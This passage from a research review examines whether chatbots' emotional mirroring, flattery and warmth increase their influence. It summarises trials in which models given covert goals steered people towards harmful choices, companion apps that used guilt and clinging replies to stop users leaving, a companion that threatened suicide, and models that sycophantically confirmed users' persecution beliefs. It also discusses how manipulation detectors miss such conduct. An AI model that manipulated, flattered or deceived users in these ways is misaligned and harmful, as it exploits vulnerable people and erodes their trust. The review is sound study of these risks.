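This weakens one part of the claim about mirroring, that trust leads to influence. If people accepted the advice because they trusted the adviser, the AI label should have reduced the advice's effect as well as their trust. Perhaps people need little trust to accept flattering advice, because they are glad to believe it, and trust matters more when an adviser asks for money. In the experiment, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. A chatbot might therefore gain more influence by seeming impartial than by seeming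 to care.

### Which ingredient matters, and when more of it backfires

The most promising explanation for why people feel that an AI understands them is that its words respond to what they have just said. In Gomez and colleagues' experiment, such responses had more effect than copied smiles and posture, and participants in the scam experiment praised the AI's listening. An AI's agreement changes what people believe about their own conduct much more than a warm style does. No experiment has yet shown that naming a user's feelings, separately from agreeing with them or paying attention, makes people more likely to do what a chatbot asks.

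Praise can work against agreement. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss driverless cars with one of four chatbots. Each chatbot began with a balanced summary. It then either stayed balanced or adopted the user's opinion, and it was either full of compliments or strictly neutral in tone. Participants rated how authentic it seemed on a scale of 1 to 7:

| Tone | Stayed balanced | Adopted the user's opinion |
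|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

When a chatbot complimented users and changed its opinion to match theirs, they suspected that it was trying to please them. When it changed its opinion without complimenting them, it seemed more authentic than when it stayed balanced. People who found the chatbot authentic also trusted it more. Sun explains in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) that people can often recognise excessive flattery, but quiet agreement is "much harder to detect".

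The effect was small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in authenticity ratings, and the chatbots did not change people's average opinion of driverless cars. Participants rated the complimentary chatbots as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 versus 4.81). Compliments also made the chatbot seem more like a social being, which was associated with higher trust.

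The experiment by Cheng and colleagues that varied style and agreement had a similar result. Their estimates imply that siding with the user raised ratings of the AI's moral character by about 0.6 points when its style was neutral, and by almost nothing when its style was warm. That difference was only just statistically significant, but two separate experiments now suggest that people become wary when a chatbot is both very friendly and very agreeable.

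Kirk and colleagues found that engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a friendliness level of λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, people liked the chatbot less and were less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. They suggest that users may dislike excessive displays of emotion or claims of lived experience from a machine.

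If they are right, the backfire comes from the AI's statements about its own feelings rather than its statements about the user's. The trial can't confirm this because the steering vector increased both kinds of statement together. An experimenter could test it by having a chatbot pay more attention to the user's feelings while claiming none of its own.

Ordinary chatbots have not reached the point where friendliness starts to put people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking, by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 was about as friendly as their own model at λ = 0.28. A company that wanted its users to grow more attached could have made such a model considerably warmer before users began to object.

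## Trials in which a language model has a hidden goal

Researchers have also run trials in which they gave a language model a goal, hid it from participants, and recorded how the participants' choices or beliefs changed. Most of the experiments on warmth gave the chatbot no such goal. The hidden-goal trials are the closest experimental evidence on the fourth link, that people end up choosing against their own interest, but none of them varied emotional mirroring by itself.

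### How much a hidden goal changes

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people three decisions each to discuss with an assistant built on GPT-4o. The decisions were financial for some people, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and emotional for others, such as how to respond to criticism at work. Each decision came with a request from an imaginary user and four options, one clearly best and three harmful. In the financial decisions, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription. In the emotional decisions, they were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

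People rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns, and the researchers treated the highest-rated option as their choice. There were three versions of the assistant:

- The neutral assistant had instructions to give unbiased help and reassurance.
- The covert assistant had instructions that awarded it 100 points if the user came to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 points for another harmful option, and none for the best one.
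- The covert assistant with strategies had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, such as charm and guilt trips.

| Decisions | Assistant | Switched to a harmful option | Switched towards the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| | Covert | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| | Covert with strategies | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
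| | Covert | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| | Covert with strategies | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The first column of percentages includes people who moved from one harmful option to another. The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures for the neutral and covert assistants (35.8 and 62.3 per cent), but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, giving the assistant a covert goal raised the rate of harmful switches by 33 percentage points in financial decisions and 30 points in emotional ones, so it had about the same effect on both. Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are easier to manipulate about money than about emotions, but users of the neutral assistant also made more harmful switches in financial decisions. The participants were choosing for an imaginary user and lost nothing by choosing badly.

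Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain pick a question they might plausibly put to a chatbot, such as whether to start investing, and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Some versions of the model had a hidden incentive, such as increasing the user's spending or collecting personal data. Each incentive also had a prosocial counterpart, such as pointing out cheaper alternatives. Before and after the chat, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement. For the question about investing, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even when the investments are high-risk.

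Beliefs moved by an average of 5.83 points when the model had a hidden incentive and 1.44 when it had none, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The 5.83 average combines two kinds of incentive with very different results. People moved about 10 points in the incentive's direction when it was harmful and slightly in the opposite direction when it was prosocial, though the second shift could easily be chance.

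The figure of 5.83 is also hard to interpret. If movement counts as positive when it follows a group's own incentive, the four groups with hidden incentives average only about 4.2 points. The average is about 5.8 only if harmful movement counts as positive in the prosocial groups. A better measure of harmful steering is the difference between the 10 points and the 1.44 points for an ordinary assistant, which is about 0.4 standard deviations.

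Shen and colleagues explain the asymmetry by people's starting views. A harmful incentive pushes people towards views they may initially resist, so their ratings can change more than under a prosocial incentive, which pushes them towards views they may already hold. Another possibility is that GPT-4o already behaves much as the prosocial instructions required, so the harmful instructions had more effect because they changed its behaviour more. By the same calculation, people in the prosocial groups moved about 1.6 points in the harmful direction, almost the same as people who talked to the ordinary assistant.

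Neither explanation means that people are drawn to advice because it is bad. Some of the statements were also fairly reasonable, such as the statement that AI can provide emotional support. Agreeing more with that after a chat isn't necessarily harmful.

In the largest of the three trials, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, a choice between a steady and a risky investment fund, and a choice between two health supplements. One group talked to a model that had a covert goal and was told to use manipulative techniques. A second group talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive or invent information. The third group read cards that favoured one side instead of talking to a chatbot.

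The table shows how many of the people who initially disagreed with the model or the cards had changed sides by the end.

| Topic | Model told to manipulate | Model given only a goal | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Investment funds | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |

When the topic was investments, a conversation with the model was much more persuasive than the cards. When it was health, this was true only if the model had instructions to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made it duller and more repetitive. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

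No group talked to a chatbot without a goal, so the trial can't separate the effect of a hidden goal from the effect of having a conversation. It also can't show that people chose badly, because the researchers randomly assigned the model to promote one fund or the other, and a saver who moved from the risky fund to the steady one might have been better off.

### How much extra techniques add

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, because the list of strategies barely changed people's choices. But their percentages imply only 38 people in each of the two covert groups for financial decisions, so the trial could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. People's ratings also followed a slightly different pattern from their choices. Relative to the neutral assistant, the covert assistant raised ratings of its preferred purchase by 0.48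 standard deviations without the strategies and 0.68 with them. In emotional decisions, the increase was larger without the strategies (0.56) than with them (0.34).

The trial has a more serious problem as a test of mirroring, because even the simpler covert assistant used emotional information. Its instructions were to work out the user's emotions, and the weaknesses that might go with their personality, before each reply. The neutral assistant also offered reassurance. The trial therefore compared emotional influence with and without a list of named tactics, and it had no unemotional assistant.

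The assistant with the list mostly chose pleasant tactics. In emotional conversations, 46 per cent of its replies used "pleasure induction" and only 5 per cent used a guilt trip. Another 3 per cent fell outside the list, and most of these reassured users and reinforced what they already thought. These replies were the closest the trial came to verbal attunement, but there were too few to draw conclusions about their effect.

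Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative techniques with an LLM judge, which looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, or turning the user against some group
- doubt about the user's environment, such as the news or other people
- doubt about the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity.

They did this only for conversations about public policy. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only a goal. Yet people's beliefs, willingness to sign a petition and donations did not differ significantly between the two groups. On other topics, the instructions sometimes had an effect, making people more likely to change sides about supplements and to become more committed to a fund they already preferred (49 versus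 42 per cent).

Users shifted less in the model's favour in conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where the model disparaged a group or cast doubt on the user's surroundings. These correlations are exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests, and the researchers revised them after finding an error in their data filtering. The direction of cause is also unclear, because appeals to fear may put people off, but a model may also turn to them when a user resists.

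The eight cues do not include mirroring, rapport or flattery, all of which El-Sayed and colleagues had listed as mechanisms of persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues chose the eight after asking outside experts which cues most threatened people's ability to deliberate. In the savings example, the judge might mark "people who move to the fund often feel relieved" as pressure to conform. But "It sounds as though this has been weighing on you all week" matches none of the eight cues, so a model that opened every reply that way could still score zero.

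The judge was also unreliable on difficult cases. It agreed with experts on 95 per cent of clear examples but with human raters on only 57 per cent of a harder set. People also disagree about these cases, so better software would not fully solve the problem.

Shen and colleagues found a similar gap between manipulative language and its effects. They ran several existing detectors of manipulation and deception over their conversations, and almost none of the scores correlated with how far people's beliefs had moved. The strongest correlation, 0.14, was for a general rating of persuasiveness. When they asked GPT-4o to predict each person's final belief from the transcript, the correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.46. A model can evidently pick up something in a conversation that matters to belief and that the detectors miss, but the trial does not show whether it is emotional.

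### Whether people notice

Most people who talked to a covert assistant in Sabour and colleagues' trial thought it had been helpful. In financial decisions, 13 per cent of those with the simpler covert assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29 per cent of those whose assistant had the list of strategies. The groups are small, but the strategies may have made the assistant's hidden motive easier to notice. In emotional decisions, the figures were only 8 and 10 per cent. The researchers did not ask about ulterior motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious than said so.

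In the DeepMind trial, people who discussed investments rated the chatbot 3.8 out of 5 on average for making their best decision its main priority. The score was the same whether or not the model had instructions to manipulate, and in both cases its actual priority was to promote one fund. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, people saw it as benevolent. The chatbot scored lower, at 2.7 to 3.0, in discussions of health, where it was also least persuasive. But people there also found it less knowledgeable and less engaging, so lower perceived benevolence may not be why it was less persuasive.

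Telling people about the goal may not help much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a product from a range in which one in five, picked at random, was sponsored. About 22 per cent chose a sponsored product when these appeared prominently in search results, compared with 61 per cent when a chatbot actively promoted them. When the products were also labelled "Sponsored" and people were warned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, 56 per cent still chose one.

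This is a more direct test than labelling a reply as AI-written, because the warning covered the chatbot's interests as well as the fact that it was an AI. The result also gives some support to Klenk's view that influence can work without being hidden. But the sponsored products were chosen at random, so they were presumably no worse on average than the others. A warning might have more effect on a saver who could see that following the advice would cost them £800 a year.

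### Information and listening

The largest experiments on persuasion by AI suggest that facts, or claims that sound like facts, persuade people more than emotional techniques do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models instructed to change their minds. Each model followed one of eight prompts, the simplest of which told it only to be as persuasive as possible.

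Models with the plain prompt moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Giving a model information about the person added only 0.4 points. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

One prompt, based on a campaigning method called deep canvassing, told the model to draw out and listen to the person's views before making any arguments. It did significantly worse than the plain prompt. This is the best evidence against the idea that a model gains influence by listening, but it doesn't test emotional mirroring, because the prompt concerned views, which people can hold without much feeling. The prompt also delayed the model's arguments. The chats averaged seven turns, so a model that used several of them to ask questions had fewer left for claims. The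 result suggests that listening is a poor substitute for arguing in a nine-minute chat about policy, but a model that put one sympathetic sentence before the same facts would have almost as much room for them.

Shen and colleagues also found that giving the model a profile of the user's personality, values and circumstances made no significant difference. This does not rule out mirroring either, because a model needs no profile to respond to a worry that someone has just typed. The versions without a profile could have mirrored users just as well.

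In a later series of experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) found that AI models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had prepared for weeks and could earn bonuses. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a human, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than coached debaters.

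Under the restriction, people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned also fell by about 12 points out of 100, and their sense of being understood fell by 7. The larger drops fit the explanation based on information. But because people also felt less understood, the experiment did not separate the effect of information from the effect of rapport.

Human persuaders who reported relying mainly on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening did no better than those who relied on facts. But they chose their own approach, and may have turned to listening when they had few arguments.

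The same paper reports an experiment with real money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, and it raised an average of 15 pence more per person than the canvassers. People also rated it as more empathetic. A model that focuses on information can therefore still seem sympathetic, which makes it hard to separate the effects of information and sympathy afterwards.

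Persuasion through information is not always harmless. In the 2025 experiments, 78 per cent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate under the other prompts, but only 62 per cent were accurate when it was told to concentrate on facts. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (r = 0.05). People who check claims this little may not become much less careful when an AI sympathises with them. An assistant selling a fund might persuade a saver as well with a mass of performance figures as with sympathy.

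### Short chats and longer relationships

In the week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues and the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendly chatbots gained people's compliance or attachment. Neither study isolated the effect of emotional technique on compliance, so their conflict with the results above may be smaller than it seems.

The short trials may also have missed a benefit of emotional tactics because they compared them with a model that had no special instructions. Modern chatbots are fairly warm by default. If most of the gain comes from seeming attentive and kind, such a model already has it, and extra tactics would add little even if a cold assistant would have persuaded far fewer people.

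Duration may still be part of the answer. A stranger's sympathy may have little effect in ten minutes but more after weeks. Sabour and colleagues found a faint sign of this in emotional decisions, where people made somewhat more harmful switches in later conversations than in earlier ones (p = 0.06). But the comparison covers only three conversations within about an hour.

Trials of single conversations could also miss effects that depend on repeated contact. In the 2026 experiments, the effect of one chat on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Anyone who wanted a lasting influence would need to repeat the conversation. Warmth seems to make people want to come back, so it could give a model more chances to persuade them without making any one conversation more persuasive.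 This would be more useful to a model trying to shape someone's politics or keep them dependent than to one that needed a single transfer of £40,000.

The topic probably matters too. A model can offer many facts about high-speed rail but few about whether to forgive a friend. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed personal matters came to rely on the chatbot more than those who discussed policy, however warm it was. Political conversations are therefore a poor test of the effects of mirroring. However, the covert goal in Sabour and colleagues' trial did no more harm in emotional decisions than in financial ones. The emotions in that trial belonged to an imaginary user, so the assistant had no real distress to mirror.

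The stakes were low in every study, so differences in stakes do not explain much. The long scam experiment asked people to install a harmless app, and the short trials involved hypothetical purchases, opinions or small bonuses. Ethical limits partly explain why the stakes were low. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental illnesses, and Shen and colleagues avoided extreme or high-stakes harms. Akbulut and colleagues name mental health, companionship and romance as areas for future work. People are most likely to bring strong feelings to a chatbot in these settings, but the trials provide the least evidence about them.

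### A trial that varies both

To find out whether mirroring helps a model achieve a hidden goal, researchers would have to vary mirroring and the presence of the goal independently. They could start with the comparison already suggested for measuring scrutiny, in which a mirroring chatbot and an attentive but unemotional one present the same facts. They could then give each chatbot a hidden goal for half of its users.

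None of these trials did this, and it is not clear that anyone has. Sabour and colleagues varied the goal and the tactics but did not include an unemotional assistant for comparison. Shen and colleagues included flattery and validation in their list of manipulative tactics but varied only the incentive and the personal information.

The invented figures below show the percentage of savers who would choose an overpriced fund under three possible outcomes.

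| Chatbot | No hidden goal | Hidden goal of selling the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive but unemotional | 20% | 45% |
| Mirroring, if it makes no difference | 20% | 45% |
| Mirroring, if it makes people choose worse in general | 30% | 55% |
| Mirroring, if it helps the model sell | 20% | 55% |

The last two rows have the same figure for the hidden goal, so researchers could not distinguish them by testing only chatbots with something to sell. In the third row, mirroring is a hazard even in an honest assistant, so a developer might reasonably reduce it everywhere. In the fourth, mirroring does no harm until someone gives the model a bad goal, and removing it would deprive savers of some comfort without correcting that goal.

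A trial would need about 2,600 people, each making one decision, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the pattern in the fourth row. That is around eleven times as many people as Sabour and colleagues had, but a quarter of the DeepMind sample. To test the effect of duration as well, the researchers could present the fund to some people in the first conversation and to others after a month of daily chats.

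## What records and interviews show about chatbots in use

In most trials, people spend an hour or less discussing topics that researchers chose. Other researchers have studied conversations that people started for their own reasons, or interviewed people about their relationships with chatbots. These studies are the best evidence on whether chatbots mirror feelings in ordinary use. They are weaker evidence about causes, because the researchers did not randomly assign users to a chatbot or give them an emotional topic to discuss.

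### Feelings in shared companion chats

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI let people talk to an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. For *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), Chu, Gerard and colleagues collected screenshots of these chats that users had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They used an AI model to transcribe more than 30,000 of them, with about 90 per cent accuracy. The typical excerpt had five messages.

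A second program scored each message from 0 to 1 for eight emotions. For all eight, a chatbot's reply scored higher when the user's message before it did, as expected if chatbots mirror their users. The table shows how much the chatbot's score rose for each one-point rise in the user's, and how the two scores compared on average over a whole conversation.

| Emotion | Rise in chatbot's score | Chatbot's average compared with user's |
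|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.33 | Higher |
| Love | 0.31 | No clear difference |
| Optimism | 0.19 | Higher |
| Sadness | 0.17 | Higher |
| Disgust | 0.12 | Lower |
| Anger | 0.11 | Lower |
| Fear | 0.09 | No clear difference |
| Surprise | 0.07 | No clear difference |

Chatbots echoed joy about three times as strongly as anger and were more cheerful than their users overall. Chu and colleagues think this positive slant probably comes from how developers train models to behave well.

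They also conclude that chatbots amplify emotions, because the chatbots' scores rose above their usual level after a strongly emotional message. But a reply can be angrier than usual and still much less angry than the message it answers. All the figures in the table are far below 1, which suggests that chatbots usually express a weaker version of the emotion in the message.

In another of their tests, the emotions in a message and its reply had an average similarity of 0.46, which is significantly above zero. The test could hardly have failed, because emotion scores can't be negative and almost any overlap would have been enough to pass. In a better test, the emotions in users' and chatbots' messages followed each other more closely in real conversations than in randomly matched pairs. That may partly reflect a shared topic, since two speakers in a sad story will both use sad words.

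The scores also measure the feeling a message expresses, which is not quite the same as mirroring. One user wrote of planning to end their life that night, and the chatbot replied "Goodbye". Another user swore at a chatbot and got an enraged scream in reply. The program would count this second exchange as matching anger, although it is closer to retaliation.

Such exchanges are probably rarer in ordinary use than on Reddit. People post the conversations they find funny, touching or shocking, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample contains too many extreme ones. The sample is good evidence that companion chatbots often match their users' emotions, but it is not good evidence of how often they do so in private.

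### Replies to goodbyes

A company that earns money from subscriptions or advertising has a reason to keep users talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when someone tries to leave. Across three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye in 11 to 23 per cent of conversations, and more often in longer ones.

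In the audit, GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sent a farewell. Two of the researchers judged whether the reply to each farewell was manipulative. On five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced none. No real users took part in the audit, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells", so it can't show how often people receive such replies.

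The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Some chatbots claimed to be hurt, pressed for an answer or hinted that they had something more to say. Others described physically stopping the user from leaving. These tactics are not emotional mirroring, because they don't reflect what the user feels.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they were to stop using the app.

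| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

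Every tactic kept people in the chat longer than the neutral reply did. The paper describes the increase as up to 14 times, but people sent only about a quarter of a message on average after the neutral reply. Even the most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half to the chat.

When the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, curiosity explained part of the extra engagement. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of it with any tactic. With all five tactics, anger was linked to more messages but not to more time, which suggests that people stayed briefly to object. These explanations are less certain than the effects themselves, because the researchers varied the chatbot's reply but only measured the emotions. Among people who wrote back and whose conversations the researchers coded, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

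In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, so it doesn't seem to need much rapport. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it was the tactic that did least to make them want to quit. A company that kept whichever replies held users longest, and checked only for complaints, would probably keep the hint.

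### Attunement in relationships with AI

Conversations lasting 15 minutes reveal little about people who have talked to the same chatbot for a year. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had entered romantic relationships with AI companions when they were 18 to 25 years old. Ten were still in the relationship and six had ended it. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories.

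Participants consistently felt that their companions understood them. Chen and Hiniker call this hyper-attunement and attribute it partly to excessive validation. One woman told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It answered that backing away protected her from being hurt and was "a very smart thing to do". She came to trust it more and asked for its judgment more often. Another woman returned to her companion because it always took her side against her boyfriend.

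The first woman's account fits the second link, that mirroring raises trust, and suggests the third, since she relied more on the companion's judgment. But besides naming her feeling, the reply told her that a habit she disliked was wise, which is closer to sycophancy. The interviews can't show whether she would have trusted a companion that recognised her discouragement but disagreed with her conclusion.

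Some companion chatbots responded to users' feelings by demanding attention to their own. When one man said he was tired of studying, his companion replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He then asked what was worrying it. Another companion blocked a woman during arguments, and she used up her free messages winning it back, so she had to pay for more.

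The companions did not always mirror their users' feelings, however. Some kept making sexual remarks after users had objected, and some picked quarrels. One threatened suicide when a woman wanted to break up with it.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design AI companions to hold on to their users. Interviews with users can show that the chatbots behave this way, but not that anyone designed them to. A user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book. The one that said it worried about being abandoned ran on ChatGPT, which is not a dedicated companion app. The sample also came partly from people who had posted publicly about their relationships, and they may have had unusually intense experiences.

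### How common heavy reliance is

Researchers at AI companies can study far more conversations, though they usually have to use software to read them. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a team from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Some classifiers checked the user's messages for behavior such as seeking support or expressing affection. Others checked the chatbot's messages, including one for mirroring.

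The team looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even in this group, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Only the top tenth showed regular emotional use, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide this small group, whom a manipulative model could harm most.

Phang and colleagues also report a 28-day trial that 981 people completed. Those who used ChatGPT the most were lonelier at the end, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence. But the researchers had randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the kind of conversation, not the time people spent, so loneliness may have led people to use ChatGPT more. The trial's engaging voice gave more emotional cues than its emotionally distant one, but users did not clearly give more in return.

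For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they could seldom see what users did next.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Signs of strong emotional attachment appeared in about 1 in 1,200 and signs of dependence in 1 in 2,500, according to the technology news site The Decoder. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

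These are shares of conversations, so they don't measure how many people are dependent. One dependent user may have hundreds of conversations, and dependence that builds over many of them may not be visible in any one. The classifier was also fairly approximate. More than 95 per cent of its ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

When Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it did so most often through sycophantic validation and seldom by inventing facts. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". Claude could have mirrored their emotions by acknowledging that they sounded frightened, without agreeing that anyone was persecuting them. Users usually sought this validation and built on it, so their beliefs often grew more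 elaborate.

### Detecting reliance in transcripts

Companion apps attract people who want a relationship, so reliance should be more common there. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were purely role-play. They defined 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance, such as turning to the AI for comfort or letting it judge one's feelings. They separately listed 35 kinds of harm.

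At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2 per cent of the conversations, but a single message was enough for a conversation to count. The most widespread behaviour was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, for example by asking about its life as a spy. Only 9.8 per cent of users' messages showed any of the behaviours, and five conversations accounted for about three-fifths of those messages. Annotators found harm in 10.5 per cent of the conversations, mostly negative emotions and dependency. Dependency counts as a harm and emotional dependence as a behaviour, so the two lists partly overlap by definition.

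Several of the harms arose when a chatbot was not attuned to its user. A man who had just told Replika that his wife was cheating on him was heartbroken and angry when it responded by asking his name. A woman was hurt that her AI partner had stopped sending her poems and imaginary flowers. Losing a chatbot's sympathy can upset people who have come to expect it, so a model with a hidden goal could pressure them by withdrawing it. Nothing in these conversations suggests that a chatbot withdrew sympathy on purpose.

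Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether openly available language models could detect the behaviours. For 12 of the 14, at least one combination of model and prompt met their standard. The other two behaviours were the rarest, with six examples between them. The reported accuracy is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same data to pick the best of many combinations and to measure its accuracy.

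The test also made the behaviours far more common than they are in real chats, with one positive example for every four negative ones. The best detector of users letting the AI judge their feelings found about 93 per cent of the cases in the test, and about 93 per cent of its alarms were correct. This means it raised a false alarm on roughly 1.75 per cent of the other messages. Annotators found only 87 real cases among 12,726 user messages. At the same rates, the detector would catch about 81 of them and raise about 221 false alarms, so nearly three in four alarms would be wrong. The real share of wrong alarms might be lower, because half of the negative examples in the test were deliberately difficult.

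These detectors also examine the user's messages rather than the chatbot's. They could help a company notice that a user is becoming dependent, but not tell whether its model is encouraging the dependence.

### What users approve of

Users can rate Claude's replies with a thumbs up or down. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Conversations in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs also scored above average. Ratings were well below average only where there were signs, often including regret, that people had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgments against their own values. Users therefore seem to mark a chatbot down only for harm they have noticed.

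Phang and colleagues mention mirroring and sycophancy among the social cues that a model might exploit to raise users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible replies during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies. Choosing the replies that scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were. The preference model was therefore less biased toward such replies than users' raw ratings were, but it did not correct the problem.

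In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic, and began to withdraw it within days. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened other signals that kept sycophancy in check. In small trials before the release, users had seemed to like the new version.

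### The model, the company or the user

When a companion chatbot tells a lonely person that only it understands them, the cause could be the model's training, the company's instructions or the user's wishes. Records of real conversations usually reflect a mix of all three.

There is good evidence that users contribute to emotional mirroring. For seven of the eight emotions that Chu and colleagues measured in the Reddit screenshots, the user was usually the first to express the emotion strongly. Many of the Claude users whose beliefs were at risk had asked for validation. People also choose their app and character, and may leave those that don't respond as they want.

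But users can't be the whole explanation. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, GPT-4o played the user on every app, yet the share of manipulative replies ranged from none to 59 per cent. That difference must come from the apps or their characters. The audit can't separate the two, because on three of the apps the researchers talked to randomly selected popular characters, which may have become popular because users liked clingy ones.

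Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In Claude's feedback data, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released new models. The rise was gradual, though, whereas a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users may also have become more willing to discuss their vulnerabilities, or that different people may have started leaving feedback.

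A company can investigate its chatbot further than someone who has only the transcripts, because it knows how it trained the model, what instructions it gave and how users responded to different versions. OpenAI used this information to link GPT-4o's behaviour to a particular training signal. The transcripts alone would have shown that the chatbot agreed with users and that they seemed to like it, but not which training signal was involved.

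## Tests of how training changes a model's empathy

Outside researchers can also link a model's behaviour to its training by training a model themselves and comparing it with the version they started from. If both versions answer the same messages, any difference in their answers comes from the training and not from the users or the app.

### Retraining models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o. They first had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in warmer language without changing the facts. They instructed it to validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and write as if to a trusted friend. These instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic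 makes them less reliable* (2025). They then trained the five models to imitate the rewritten replies, without rewarding them for pleasing anyone.

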